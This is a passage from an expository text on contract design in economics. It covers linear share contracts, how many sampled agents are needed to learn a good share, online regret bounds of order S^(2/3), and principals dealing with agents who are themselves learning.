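The limit is useful only if agents with quite different costs all contribute to welfare, which Alon and colleagues call sufficient uncertainty. If low costs are at least as common as higher ones and costs start at 0, some share earns the principal at least a quarter of the highest welfare. If costs start above 0, and agents with up to three times the lowest cost account for no more than a third of the welfare, some share earns at least a ninth. These fractions are low partly because no contract could earn all the welfare, and Alon and colleagues advise against taking them too literally. They care more that the fractions don't shrink as the number of actions grows, whereas they can when the principal knows the agent's costs.

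A single share is exactly optimal when unit costs are spread evenly between 0 and some maximum, and no work would be worth doing at a unit cost of twice that maximum. If θ is spread evenly between 0 and 3 in the running example, a share of 1/2 leaves the firm 1.67 on average, and no menu leaves it more.

Even when costs are widely spread, the loss from using a share can grow with the number of actions. Alon and colleagues construct a case in which unit costs are spread evenly over a wide range, but only agents very close to the lowest cost can produce anything worth the effort, so the principal is in effect dealing with one known agent. The loss can also be large when agents differ in their output probabilities as well as their cost of effort. Alon and colleagues cite work by Matteo Castiglioni and others in which the loss can then grow with the number of types, even if each agent has only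 two actions.

### Learning the share from a sample

If the principal doesn't know how costs are distributed, she can try to learn the distribution. Høgsgaard gives the example of a music platform that tests different royalty rates on a small group of musicians before choosing one rate for everybody. From this sample, the platform can work out what it would have earned on average at any share, then pick the share with the highest average.

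Høgsgaard proves that this share comes within ε of the best possible average payoff, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the sample size is of order

ln(1/δ)/ε²,

with outputs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The number of actions doesn't matter. Halving the permitted error takes four times as many agents, while making a failure ten times less likely adds only a fixed number. Estimating the payoff of one share that the principal had picked in advance would take a sample of the same order. An earlier lower bound, which needs only two types of agent with two actions each, shows that no method can do with a smaller order.

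The result describes how the sample size grows and is not a practical recommendation. The proof uses a sample of 13,824 × ln(4/δ)/ε² agents, or about 24 million if ε and δ are both 0.05. Høgsgaard did not try to reduce the constant.

The number of actions drops out because the average output in the sample never falls as the share rises, even though each agent can have as many breakpoints as actions. If we divide the possible outputs from 0 to 1 into steps of height ν, the average output passes through each step at most once. There are therefore at most about 1/ν stretches of shares on which it changes by at most ν. One share from each stretch, together with an evenly spaced grid, can represent all the others. With thousands of actions, the output curve has more jumps, but most of them must be small.

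### Learning the share by trial

A principal without a sample has to learn while she is paying agents. In *The Sample Complexity of Online Contract Design*, Zhu, Bates and colleagues (2022) study a principal who deals with a new agent in each of S rounds, as on a crowdsourcing platform. She posts a contract, the agent chooses his best action, and she sees only the output. Her regret is how much less she earns in total than she would have earned with the best fixed contract. When each contract is a share of output, Zhu and colleagues show that the lowest achievable regret is of order S^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors.

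A simple strategy explains the exponent. The principal tries only K evenly spaced shares. The best share may fall between two of them, but using the next one up costs her at most 1/K more per round, because a higher share never lowers output. Over S rounds, this loss is at most S/K. Standard methods for finding the best of K options by trial add a loss of order √(KS). The two losses are equal when K = S^(1/3), and each is then S^(2/3). For a million rounds, she would try 100 shares and lose on the order of 10,000 in total, or 0.01 per round.

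Learning is much slower if the principal can set a separate payment for each output. Zhu and colleagues show that with m possible outputs, the worst-case regret is at least of order S^(1 − 1/(m + 2)). With ten outputs and a million rounds, this is about 0.3 per round, or 30 times the loss for shares. Dütting and colleagues explain the difference by which changes in pay are safe. Raising a share never leads the agent to switch to a worse action, but raising the pay for a single output may. The safe change to separate payments is to give the agent a small fraction of everything the principal would otherwise keep, as in the repair described earlier, but with many outputs this still leaves far too many contracts to try. The lower bound relies on agents with a very large number of actions, so learning may be easier when the agent has only a few.

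An algorithm by Chien-Ju Ho and colleagues achieved a regret bound of S^(2/3)√m, as *Regret Minimization for Piecewise Linear Rewards* (2025) notes, and Zhu and colleagues later removed the dependence on the number of outputs. *Harnessing the Continuous Structure* reduces the regret to about √S, or 1,000 for a million rounds, if the principal's average payoff has a single best share and curves smoothly around it. The principal then loses little by choosing a share slightly above or below the best one. *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions* (2026) reports that under other extra assumptions the regret is at most of order log log S, which hardly grows with S.

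### When the agent learns too

The agent may also be learning, like a new employee who gradually finds out which efforts are worthwhile. An earlier section described an agent who responds to the average share offered so far, and a principal who gains by paying him well for half of the rounds and then nothing. Guruganesh and colleagues prove that a principal who offers only shares does best against such an agent by offering one fixed share for part of the time and then a share of 0 for the rest. Both the fixed share and the time to switch are easy to compute.

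In the earlier example, the agent ended up with almost nothing. But Guruganesh and colleagues find many cases in which both the principal and the agent do better than under the best fixed share, because the high share at the start gets the agent to do more productive work. Both gains can be arbitrarily large.

The plan fails against an agent who reviews his choices more carefully. In the example, the agent takes the middle action only in the unpaid rounds. If he checked whether another action would have been better in those rounds, he would find that doing nothing was better. Against an agent who reviews every action this way, the principal can do no better than offer the best fixed share.

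The principal also needs to know how long the relationship will last. In the example, the agent's average share has fallen to 1/3 by the last round, and below that he stops working. If the relationship went on for half as long again with no pay, the principal's average would drop from 5/12 to about 0.28 per round, below the 1/3 that the best fixed share would have earned. Guruganesh and colleagues prove that the advantage she can guarantee over a fixed share shrinks as she becomes more uncertain about the length, approaching zero as the range of possible lengths grows.
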